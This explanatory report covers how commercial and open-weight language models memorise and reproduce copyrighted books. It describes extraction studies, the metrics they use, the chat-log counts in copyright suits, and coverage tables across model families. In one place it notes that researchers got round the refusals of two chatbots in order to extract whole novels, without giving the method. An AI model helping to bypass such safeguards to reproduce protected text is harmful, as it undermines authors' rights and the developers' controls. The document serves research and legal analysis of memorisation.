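# Verbatim memorisation of popular books by commercial chatbots, and what it implies about deduplicating training data

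## What does it mean for a chatbot to have memorised a book?

A machine learning model has memorised a piece of its training text if it has encoded that text closely enough for someone to recover it from the model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which developers train on enormous collections of text, including books. Parts of some of those books can be recovered from the models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got one commercial chatbot to output nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word, though most of their attempts on other books yielded far less.

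The word "memorise" suggests a pupil learning a poem. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, call it an unfortunate choice for that reason, because the technical term implies no likeness to human memory. Its technical meaning is easier to understand from how a model produces text.

### From text to weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

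Training sets those probabilities. The training program has the model predict each next token in a stretch of real text, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. It does this over trillions of tokens. For example, if the training data include fairy tales, the model will probably rate "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). To write at length, the software picks a token, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. It can pick the most likely token every time, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can produce different outputs.

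This procedure doesn't require a model to copy any particular text, but it doesn't prevent copying either. "Once upon a time" occurs in thousands of stories, so a model that continues the phrase correctly has learned something general about English. But if training has raised the probability of the right next token at every point in one particular chapter, including surnames and odd adjectives that general knowledge of English wouldn't predict, then picking likely tokens one after another reproduces the chapter. Technology companies defending copyright suits often say that their models hold only "patterns" or "statistical correlations". Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that this is true but doesn't rule out memorisation, because a sufficiently detailed pattern can describe a text exactly.

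Weights still differ from a stored file. Anyone can open a file and find or delete a sentence, but weights hold learned statistical relationships, as Lemley and Cooper put it, and nobody can read page 40 directly from them. Finding out whether page 40 is recoverable usually requires running the model and checking its output. Lawyers disagree about what to call this. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI, told The Atlantic (*AI's Memorization Crisis*, 2026) that he was unsure whether a model "contains" a copy of a book or holds instructions for making one on request. Either way, if a model running on its own outputs a long passage that nobody has just supplied to it, the information that fixes those words in that order must be in the weights, because the model has no other source for it.

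### From base model to chatbot

This first phase of training produces a base model, which only continues text. If given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because the training data also contains lists of questions. Developers therefore train the model further, on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of its outputs, until it responds as a conversation partner would.

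This later training also teaches it to decline some requests, which can include requests to recite protected text. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI rule that the assistant must respect creators and their intellectual property, with song lyrics and paywalled articles as the examples. The company can also surround the model with other software, such as a filter that checks each output against a database of copyrighted works and blocks a match. A user on a chat page interacts with this whole system, of which the model is one component.

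None of this reliably removes memorised text from the weights. Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the early studies of memorisation, describes in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025) how he and his colleagues tested ChatGPT after this later training. With the right prompt, it still output text from its training data, though most of what they recovered was boilerplate that appears all over the internet.

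A model can hold text that its chatbot will not output, so a refusal is weak evidence about what the weights contain. Two of the four chatbots that Ahmed and colleagues tested declined at first to continue a book, and one of those two went on to output nearly the whole of *Harry Potter*. A chatbot that doesn't refuse may still fail to produce a memorised passage because the prompt doesn't lead to it. Carlini reports that prompting with 500 words of the surrounding text brings out memorised material much more easily than prompting with 50. Chatbots are also harder to test this way than base models, because they have learned to reply to their input instead of continuing it.

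Whether a chatbot reproduces a memorised passage also depends on chance. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave several base models the start of the famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that calls Tom and Daisy "careless people". Meta's Llama 1 30B had about a 35 per cent probability of continuing it exactly. Someone who tried once would probably have seen a garbled version and might have concluded that the model had not memorised the sentence.

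### Memorised, extracted, copied or looked up

Memorisation is a property of the model, and extraction is something that happens in its outputs. Cooper (2026) stresses this distinction in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* because people use the two words interchangeably. Extracting a text means getting the model to output what it has memorised. (Cooper and Grimmelmann reserve "extraction" for deliberate attempts and say "regurgitation" when the user may not have been trying, but the output is the same.) Successful extraction is the usual proof of memorisation. Failure proves much less, and it does not show that the book was absent from the training data. Cooper and colleagues tested models known to have been trained on certain books, and they could extract nothing distinctive from many of those books.

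A chatbot can also output text from a book without having memorised it. If a user types "Repeat after me" followed by the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, a chatbot can output the sentence even if its training data contained none of Jane Austen's writing, because it only has to copy from the prompt. The example is adapted from Cooper, who uses a different novel.

Web search is a less obvious case of the same thing. Many chatbots can call a search tool, which fetches a page (a free online edition of the novel, say) and places its text in the model's input alongside the user's question. The model is then copying from its input again, even though the user typed none of the copied words. Somebody who watches a chatbot print a chapter with search switched on learns almost nothing about the model's weights. A test of memorisation needs search switched off and a prompt that does not contain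 the words being counted as memorised.

### Why fifty tokens

The standard test splits 100 tokens of training text in half. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and the model passes if it outputs the next 50, called the suffix, exactly. In a shorter example, the prefix might be "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single man in possession", and the suffix "of a good fortune, must be in want of a wife."

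That suffix is eleven words long, which is too short. According to Cooper, the usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, and Austen's whole sentence has only 23. A better test would use the opening sentence as the prefix and ask for the novel's second sentence ("However little known the feelings or views of such a man may be", and so on). That sentence has nearly fifty words, so an exact match would meet the minimum.

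The reason for a minimum is arithmetic. The probability that a model outputs an exact suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given everything before it:

P(suffix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A model that writes good English but was never trained on a particular passage would, on a generous estimate, have an even chance of producing the right token at each step. It would then match five tokens in a row once in 32 attempts, and fifty in a row about once in a quadrillion. Cooper and colleagues calculate that even at 90 per cent per token, an exact 50-token match occurs only about 0.5 per cent of the time, and a 100-token match about 0.003 per cent. A model that reproduces 50 tokens with any regularity must therefore be assigning very high probabilities to nearly all of them, including the surprising words.

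As a check, the researchers also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on a book it could not have memorised, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, after the model's training data had been collected. They ran the test on some 62,000 overlapping passages covering the entire text. Excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely 50-token suffix had a probability on the order of one in 10 quadrillion.

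This result bears on two comparisons people often make when arguing about memorisation. The first is the monkey at the typewriter, which will produce Shakespeare if it types for long enough. A language model strongly favours grammatical, plausible English, so it is far *more* likely than random typing to match a short, ordinary phrase by coincidence, which is a good reason to distrust matches of five or six words. The second comes from the economist Tyler Cowen, who joked that a toothpick contains today's *New York Times* if you measure it in exactly the right way, with the measuring equivalent to a prompt. If the prompt supplied the text, as this comparison implies, a long enough prompt should draw out an unseen novel as readily as a memorised one. Cooper and colleagues supplied up to 800 tokens of the 2025 novel at a time and still could not get its next 50.

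The 50-token threshold is a convention, and it can err in both directions. A model can predict a list of consecutive page numbers well past 50 tokens without having memorised it. A model that outputs Austen's second sentence with one comma missing fails an exact test, even though the sentence clearly came from her book. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the definitions in use, some of which allow for small differences by counting the edits needed to turn the output into the original and accepting any number below a set limit. Text that matches apart from such differences is near-verbatim.

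### Repeats in the training data

A duplicate is a second, identical copy of a text in a training dataset. A near-duplicate has small differences, such as an edition of *Pride and Prejudice* with modernised commas or a scan with some letters misread by software. Deduplication removes these repeats before training, by dropping whole documents or cutting shorter repeated spans out of them. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset during training. Developers may use several epochs for some sources, so a model can train on a book repeatedly even if the dataset holds only one copy.

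When a model recites a text, repetition in its training data is a likely cause, because each repeat adjusts the model further towards the same words. Xiong and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which models trained on the original data output memorised tokens ten times as often as models trained on a deduplicated version. But a chatbot's ability to recite a novel does not by itself show that its developer never deduplicated the data.

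Deduplicating a book is harder than it looks, because other texts quote it. The "careless people" sentence from *The Great Gatsby* also appears in a great many blogs, essays and personal web pages, so a developer could delete every spare copy of the novel and still train on that sentence repeatedly. Carlini also cautions that when memorised text is said to have occurred only once, the count covers only exact copies, and an almost identical passage might have been present a million other times. If a chatbot can recite a book, we therefore need to find out whether the book was repeated in its training data and whether removing the repeats would have prevented the recitation.

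## How much of a well-known book have commercial chatbots reproduced?

Ahmed and colleagues ran the fullest test so far on commercial chatbots. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models with their safeguards in place: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They recovered nearly the full text of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most other combinations of book and model produced a few pages or less.

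### The books and the procedure

Eleven of the thirteen books are still under copyright in the United States: the first and fourth Harry Potter novels, *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *The Catcher in the Rye*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code*, *The Hunger Games*, *Catch-22* and *The Duchess War*. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. The researchers picked most of the thirteen because an earlier study had found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so the results can't be generalised to the average book.

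The companies have not published lists of their training data. But all thirteen books are in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have trained on, and all came out years before the models' training cutoffs. As a negative control, the researchers added Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which came out on 31 July 2025 and was almost certainly not in the models' training data.

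For each book, the researchers gave the model only the first sentence or two, cut off partway. A model passed this test if it produced at least 60 per cent of the rest of the passage in one unbroken run of words. The researchers then had it repeatedly continue from its own output until it stopped, refused or reached a limit they had set. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 declined at first, and the researchers had to get round their safeguards.

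In one respect this is harder than the standard test with a 50-token prefix and suffix, in which the researcher supplies fresh text from the book for every passage. Here, a model that departs from the book in chapter two has to continue from its own invented text, so it may never return to the real text, even if it has memorised chapter nine. Ahmed and colleagues found that in most cases the model reproduced at least part of the first chapter, but it often diverged after that.

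### Near-verbatim recall

An exact match is too strict a standard for a whole novel, so the researchers built a measure that they call near-verbatim recall, which is the share of a book's words that appear in the model's output in order, in long and almost exact passages. They first even out trivial differences, such as capital letters and styles of quotation mark. A program then works through four steps:

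1. It finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output, and that come in the same order in both.
2. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, and discards any result shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words, and discards anything shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words in the surviving blocks and divides by the number of words in the book.

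At both joining steps, the gap between two passages must be about as long in the output as in the book. This prevents the program from joining unrelated passages.

Suppose a story is 1,000 words long, and a model's output matches 60 words of it, changes one word, matches another 15, changes six, and matches another 40. A page of text that isn't in the story follows, and then a final run of 70 matching words. In the second step, the program joins the runs of 60 and 15 into a block of 75. Every piece is now longer than 20 words, so the program keeps them all. In the third step, it joins the 75 and the 40 into a block of 115. The run of 70 is too far away to join and too short to count by itself, so the program discards it.

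recall = 115 ÷ 1,000 = 11.5 per cent

The output actually contained 185 words of the story. The discarded run of 70 words is nearly twice the minimum that researchers usually require to claim extraction, so the measure undercounts. It also leaves out changed words inside a joined block. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, formatting differences broke the match into six pieces. The program joined them into a block that spans 150 words of the novel and counted only the 141 that matched exactly.

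Retelling a book in new words doesn't count as reproducing it. After the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote its own version of the prologue, in which the young knight Ser Waymar faces the Others alone in the snow. The names and events come from the novel, but the sentences are new, so recall for that run was zero or close to it. Ahmed and colleagues noticed thousands of words of such retelling from all four models but did not try to measure it.

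### What they recovered

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, near-verbatim recall was 95.8 per cent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.0 per cent on GPT-4.1, 76.8 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent on Grok 3. An appendix to the same paper gives slightly lower figures of 92.3, 3.9, 74.0 and 69.0 per cent. The table shows percentage recall for all thirteen books.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
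|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | not run | 9.4 | 14.8 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8 | 4.0 | 76.8 | 70.3 |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | under 1 | 0 | under 1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | under 1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | under 1 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
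| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | under 1 | under 1 | 1.3 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | under 1 | under 1 | 0 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | under 1 | failed opening test | 0 | 0 |
| *Catch-22* | under 1 | failed opening test | under 1 | 0 |
| *The Duchess War* | failed opening test | failed opening test | failed opening test | failed opening test |

Forty-five pairings passed the opening test and went on to the long continuation. Of these, 34 ended with recall of 10 per cent or less, and the median was about 2 per cent. Eight of the eleven higher results came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper's most famous result, for the first Harry Potter book, is its least typical, because no other title passed 15 per cent on more than one model.

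A small percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. The 4 per cent from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words of *Harry Potter*, all from the first chapter. Grok 3's 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, is about 3,700 words. The limit on the length of a run can also lower the percentage for long books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 70,000 matching words of *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, nearly as many as of the first book. It reached the limit after writing about 97,000 words, and the novel has 198,000, so its recall could not have exceeded 49 per cent even if every word had matched.

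The individual passages are long too. For the first Harry Potter book, the longest near-verbatim block was 6,658 words from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 821 from GPT-4.1, 9,070 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6,337 from Grok 3. Nine thousand words is about thirty pages of a paperback. By comparison, the longest exact string that researchers extracted from ChatGPT in a 2023 study was a little over 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words.

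None of the near-complete copies is exact. The output for *The Great Gatsby* has the highest recall, but it lacks about 1,200 of the novel's words and has about 5,200 extra ones, many of them in long passages that the model repeated.

Producing the long continuation of the first Harry Potter book cost $119.97 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $8.16 on Grok 3, $2.44 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and $1.37 on GPT-4.1. Runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost between $11 and $189, and the most expensive, for *Beloved*, recovered 2 per cent of the book. Most Gemini runs cost less than a dollar.

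Every model failed the opening test on two books. One was the control, a novel from July 2025 that none of them could have trained on, so failure was expected. The other was *The Duchess War*, a historical romance that Courtney Milan self-published in 2012. That book is in Books3, so some of the four models may well have trained on it, and the result shows only that this procedure could not extract it.

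### How far the numbers can be trusted

The figures are solid as a record of what these models did output. The trouble starts when people compare the columns of the table.

Ahmed and colleagues mostly report only the run that recovered the most text for each book and model. They also tuned the set-up separately for each model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they chose the settings that recovered the most of the first Harry Potter book and used them for the other twelve, although other settings would have recovered more of some of those books. The tuning may therefore explain some of the drop from 76.8 per cent to single figures. For reasons like these, the researchers decline to rank the models. They state that they do not claim Claude 3.7 Sonnet memorises more than the other three, although its column in the table might give that impression.

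The low numbers for GPT-4.1 are hard to interpret because every long run on that model ended in a refusal. On *Harry Potter* it stopped with the message "That is the end of Chapter One," which leaves open how much of chapter two it has memorised. The researchers recovered more text from the same model with a more intensive procedure that supplied more of each book. In early trials on the ChatGPT web page, they also got the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not reliably do through the programming interface used for the main experiments. All the percentages are therefore lower bounds, and probably loose ones. In a separate study, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the whole of the first Harry Potter book when researchers had full control over how the model chose its words.

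The results are also more than a year old. Anthropic removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat page by the end of November 2025. In December, after giving the companies 90 days' notice, Ahmed and colleagues found that their procedure still worked on some of the four systems. Nobody appears to have published a whole-book test of any model released in 2026. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) used older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1), which it trained further on book excerpts and then tested on other books. How much of *Harry Potter* a current chatbot would output is therefore unknown. Newer models may have better safeguards, or may have memorised more, or both.

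### When nobody is trying to extract anything

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much existing text chatbots reproduce when given the kinds of requests most people make, such as drafting a letter or answering a question. They wrote or collected nearly 3,700 ordinary prompts covering 15 kinds of writing, including travel blogs, film reviews, tutorials and letters of recommendation, and gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They then searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to the answers.

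The overlap rate is the share of an answer's characters that belong to strings of at least 50 characters found verbatim online. It excludes anything the model could have copied from the prompt. The average rate ranged from about 7 to 15 per cent, depending on the model. Rates were similar in some 73,000 real conversations from two public collections, mostly with older models.

A fifty-character match is only eight or nine words long, though, and many of the matches are phrases anybody might write. One model's tutorial on changing a tyre repeated a tyre maker's instructions for removing the lug nuts, a step that there are few ways to describe. To see how much of the overlap was chance, the researchers ran the same search on texts that people had written for similar tasks. On average, these texts overlapped with the web less than the models' texts did. The most extreme copying was in the human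 texts, however, and the researchers attributed it to plagiarism. They also had the models write news articles about real events. The overlap was almost twice as high for events before the end of a model's training data as for later ones, so memorisation explains a good part of the overlap.

Long matches were rare. About 2.5 per cent of the answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000 characters, which is around 170 words and so above the 100-word minimum in near-verbatim recall. Asking a model to be creative lowered the average overlap but did not eliminate these long passages.

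The models copied least when writing fiction. They copied at least three times as much when explaining something as when writing creatively, and half of their stories for prompts from a Reddit writing forum contained no 50-character match. Encyclopaedia-style entries averaged more than 27 per cent. These findings concern web pages and models from 2024 or earlier, so they are only indirect evidence about novels and current chatbots. But they suggest that someone who asks for an original story is unlikely to get pages copied from someone else's.

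### The chat logs in the copyright cases

Direct evidence of chatbots reproducing books in ordinary use comes from lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and the court now handles that case together with similar ones brought by other publishers and a group of authors. In September 2026 all three sides in the Times case set out their arguments for a ruling before trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Their filings include counts of how often real users received copied text.

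A rate of 0.00012 per cent comes from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which the company filed on 4 September in the news publishers' cases. OpenAI had produced a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Its expert searched them for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying:

24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.00012 per cent

The publishers' own experts also searched for copying. OpenAI reports that they found a rate of 0.00011 per cent for the Times and the Daily News group together, and lower rates for the other publishers. The longest verbatim passages they found were 29 and 43 words.

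The counts are lower still for books. In its brief in the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) says its expert searched the same 20 million conversations for 212 books and found 14 passages, a rate of 0.00007 per cent. Twelve of the passages were 32 words or shorter, and the other two had 67 and 122 words. Only those two are long enough to count as extraction by the usual standard of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and only the 122-word passage would meet the 100-word minimum that Ahmed and colleagues set.

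The authors' side found 31 passages in 108 million conversations. That sample probably includes logs from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million of these older logs, which would bring the original 20 million to 108 million. If the authors did search the older logs, ChatGPT rarely recited their books even before the filter.

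Microsoft (2026) gives a similar count for its Copilot assistant. Microsoft's expert searched 8.2 million conversations and found 24 responses with at least 30 words in a row from one of the 212 books, or 0.00029 per cent. He found nothing for 202 of the books. However, Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that the sample consists of conversations that mentioned the news publishers' websites. This makes it an odd sample for judging novels, because people discussing a news site are probably not asking for text from a novel.

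The count depends heavily on the method. In the same report, another expert found a much larger number, with 59,545 of the 8.2 million Copilot logs (about 0.7 per cent) sharing at least 16 words with news content. But 16 words is a low threshold, and the system had given the model this content along with the question, so a match isn't evidence of memorisation.

### What the publishers dispute

The two sides' counts of verbatim copying are close, at least as OpenAI presents them, but the publishers object mainly to the evidence behind the counts. In July 2026 The New York Times (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, arguing that the company had failed to preserve its output logs. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting conversations and of concealing, for two years, tools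 that could have searched ChatGPT's outputs for their articles. If the missing logs contained more copying than the surviving ones, the rate is too low, but outsiders have no way to check this.

A letter to the court from OpenAI (2025) cites the publishers' earlier estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the outputs in the sample would contain relevant material. Applied to 20 million conversations, that would be 200 to 1,200, compared with the 24 that OpenAI's expert found. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because "relevant" is a looser category than "verbatim".

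Both sides calculate their rates by dividing by all conversations in the sample, including those about recipes, spreadsheets and homework, in which nobody would expect a passage from a novel. A rate per request for a book's text would reveal much more about the model, and it would surely be higher. The searches also covered only the works in the lawsuits, so a recited page of any other book would not be counted. Even at a rate of 0.00007 per cent, a billion conversations would contain about 700 passages from those 212 books, most of them a sentence or two long.

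The experts in these cases also tried to make the models reproduce text. OpenAI's expert prompted OpenAI's models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in over 68,000 outputs. When he used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, the models reproduced 2.3 per cent of the text on average. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, and OpenAI says they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works they tested for.

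An expert for the authors made some 5.3 million attempts to extract text. According to Microsoft, fewer than 1 per cent produced even a 30-word match, but the longest passage he obtained was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI correctly points out that this is only 0.62 per cent of the novel, but it is also about six consecutive pages. The models in the case run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and none is among the four that Ahmed and colleagues tested. The court record and the 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet are therefore evidence about different systems.

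They also measure different things. The logs show how often users receive copied text, which depends on what they ask for and on the safeguards as well as on what the model has memorised. A model could have memorised whole novels and still show a very low rate in the logs, because hardly anyone tries to extract them. OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 in 20 million in a brief on 23 October, which PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that, as of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling.

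## Which books are memorised, and by which models?

Refusals, filters and length limits all lower the memorisation figures for commercial chatbots. Researchers can avoid these obstacles with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without filters. They can also choose a base model, which has not been trained to refuse. Open-weight models let them read the exact probability of every possible next token, which companies rarely provide in full for commercial models.

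Cooper and colleagues used this access to test 200 books from Books3 on 14 open-weight models. They found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost completely, but most of the 200 hardly at all. The other models had generally memorised less. All 14 date from 2024 or earlier, and the results may not hold for newer models.

### The probability of one passage

A researcher has to request a passage from a commercial chatbot many times to measure how often the chatbot outputs it. If a model's weights are available, the researcher can instead run the model once over a 100-token passage from the book and note the probability it gives to each of the last 50 tokens, given the real text before that token. The product of these 50 probabilities is the extraction probability, the chance that the model would output exactly those 50 tokens if prompted with the first 50. Because the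 model doesn't have to generate any text, a passage that would come out once in a thousand attempts takes no more computation to detect than one that would come out every time.

At 90 per cent per token the product is about 0.5 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is about 0.0014 per cent. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1 per cent. To reach that threshold, the model has to average about 87 per cent per token. It can give at most three of the 50 correct tokens a probability of only 10 per cent, and with three it must be certain of the other 47. The researchers chose the threshold to be cautious, since books that the models could not have seen score many orders of magnitude lower. In a follow-up, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the threshold from text outside the training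 data.

### From passages to a whole book

A model may complete a passage that begins at one word and fail on a passage that begins a few words later. Outsiders also rarely know how a developer split its books for training. Cooper and colleagues therefore test 100-token passages starting every ten characters from the beginning of a book to the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages.

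They then calculate coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose extraction probability passes a chosen threshold. Suppose a story is 2,000 characters long, and two suffixes pass. One runs from character 501 to 700 and the other from 601 to 800. Together they span 300 characters, because the overlap counts once:

coverage = 300 ÷ 2,000 = 15 per cent

This measure is generous in one way. Fifty tokens are roughly 200 characters, so about twenty suffixes span any given character, and only one of them has to pass for that character to count. Each test also prompts the model with a new passage from the book. Nobody could pirate a novel this way, because they would already need about half of it for the prompts. They might also need a thousand attempts for some passages, with no way to tell which attempt was right. High coverage shows that the weights contain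 the text in pieces, but not whether the model can produce those pieces in one continuous run.

### Averages hide individual books

Earlier studies usually took random passages from a training dataset and reported the share that a model reproduced. By that measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised about 0.6 per cent of Books3. Companies defending copyright suits cite such averages when they call memorisation a rare bug.

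Individual books differ widely from the average. For the same model, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is 90.89 per cent at a threshold of 1 per cent, 75.44 per cent at 10 per cent, and 43.26 per cent at 50 per cent. The last figure means that over two fifths of the book lies in passages the model would reproduce exactly at least half the time. *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, has coverage of 0.38, 0.28 and 0.12 per cent at the same thresholds.

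The 0.6 per cent is a share of passages and the 90.89 per cent a share of characters. They are not strictly comparable, because coverage tends to be the higher of the two measures. But *Sandman Slim* is measured in the same generous way as *Harry Potter* and still scores almost nothing. A low average is also compatible with a high figure for a single book. If a model had memorised all of one book and nothing from 199 others of equal length, its average would be 0.5 per cent.

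### Comparing the models

The table gives percentage coverage at the 0.1 per cent threshold for six of the books. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of weights. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, and the research group EleutherAI trained Pythia on it. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which develops Qwen) and Google (which develops Gemma) have not disclosed whether they used it for their models. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books.

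| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *1984* | *Pride and Prejudice* | *Ulysses* | *Beloved* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 1 13B | 2.0 | 16.8 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 16.2 | 56.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1 65B | 34.8 | 67.3 | 72.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36.4 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 10.1 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
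| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 65.7 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.3 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 76.1 | 12.5 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V1 67B | 12.0 | 12.5 | 33.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.2 | 30.6 | 27.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21.5 | 19.2 | 10.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Phi 4 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Llama 3.1 70B has memorised *1984* from beginning to end, but the novel's coverage figure is lower than one might expect because coverage is a share of the whole Books3 file. That file also contains an editor's foreword and an appendix, which the model has not memorised.

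Larger models memorise more. Llama 3.1 8B covers 2.6 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, while the 70B version covers 96.3 per cent. But size is only part of the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B is smaller than Pythia 12B, yet it covers more than half of *Pride and Prejudice*, while Pythia covers under 1 per cent. The two models also differ in how they were trained and in the rest of their training data.

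The Llama family allows a closer comparison, because Meta built every generation and used Books3 for each. Cooper and colleagues report that newer Llama models typically memorise more than older ones of similar size. For *Harry Potter* at the stricter 1 per cent threshold, coverage rises from 25.48 per cent on Llama 1 65B to 90.89 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B, while Pythia 12B has 0.40 per cent. Among the large models, most of the increase came with Llama 3. Coverage rose only slightly from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and for some books it fell. It dropped from 19.8 to 15.0 per cent for *The Hobbit* and from 73.1 to 49.7 per cent for John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, then rose sharply for both in Llama 3. The most striking change in the table is for *Ulysses*, of which Llama 1 65B had memorised hardly any and Llama 3.1 70B has memorised about three quarters.

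Other developers' models of about the same size have memorised less, but their ranking varies by book. Qwen 2.5 72B covers nearly five times as much of *Harry Potter* as DeepSeek V1 67B, yet DeepSeek covers more of *Pride and Prejudice*. Qwen also covers 80.5 per cent of *On Liberty*, close to Llama 3.1 70B's 90.8 per cent. A developer's training choices therefore affect which books a model memorises as well as how much it memorises overall.

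When a model has memorised only a little of a book, that part is often the same for every developer's model. The seven largest models all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet. A model could learn these without training on the novel, so Gemma 2 27B's 0.7 per cent coverage of *Beloved* does not show that Google trained it on the whole book.

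### Regenerating a whole book

Coverage is the combined result of short passages, each generated from its own prompt taken from the real text. To test whether a model could write out a whole book by itself, Cooper and colleagues tried the most promising case, Llama 3.1 70B on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

The researchers gave the model a start-of-text marker followed by the novel's opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D", which is six tokens. The model then wrote 50 tokens at a time. The program added each new piece to the prompt for the next and dropped the oldest tokens once the prompt reached 3,000. After that, the only text from the book in the prompt was what the model had reproduced.

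The researchers chose the words using beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once (eight in this case) and keeps those with the highest total probability. Picking the most likely token at each step can miss a much more probable continuation that begins with a slightly less likely token. Beam search is more likely to find it, and it involves no randomness, so anyone who repeats the procedure with the same settings should get the same text.

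At the end of a chapter, the model tended to output the marker that ends a text, so the program replaced this marker with the heading of the next chapter, such as "CHAPTER THREE". With only that adjustment, about 100 lines of ordinary code produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

Cooper and colleagues compared the two texts word by word and got a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marks for italics. Very occasionally, the model skipped a one-line paragraph.

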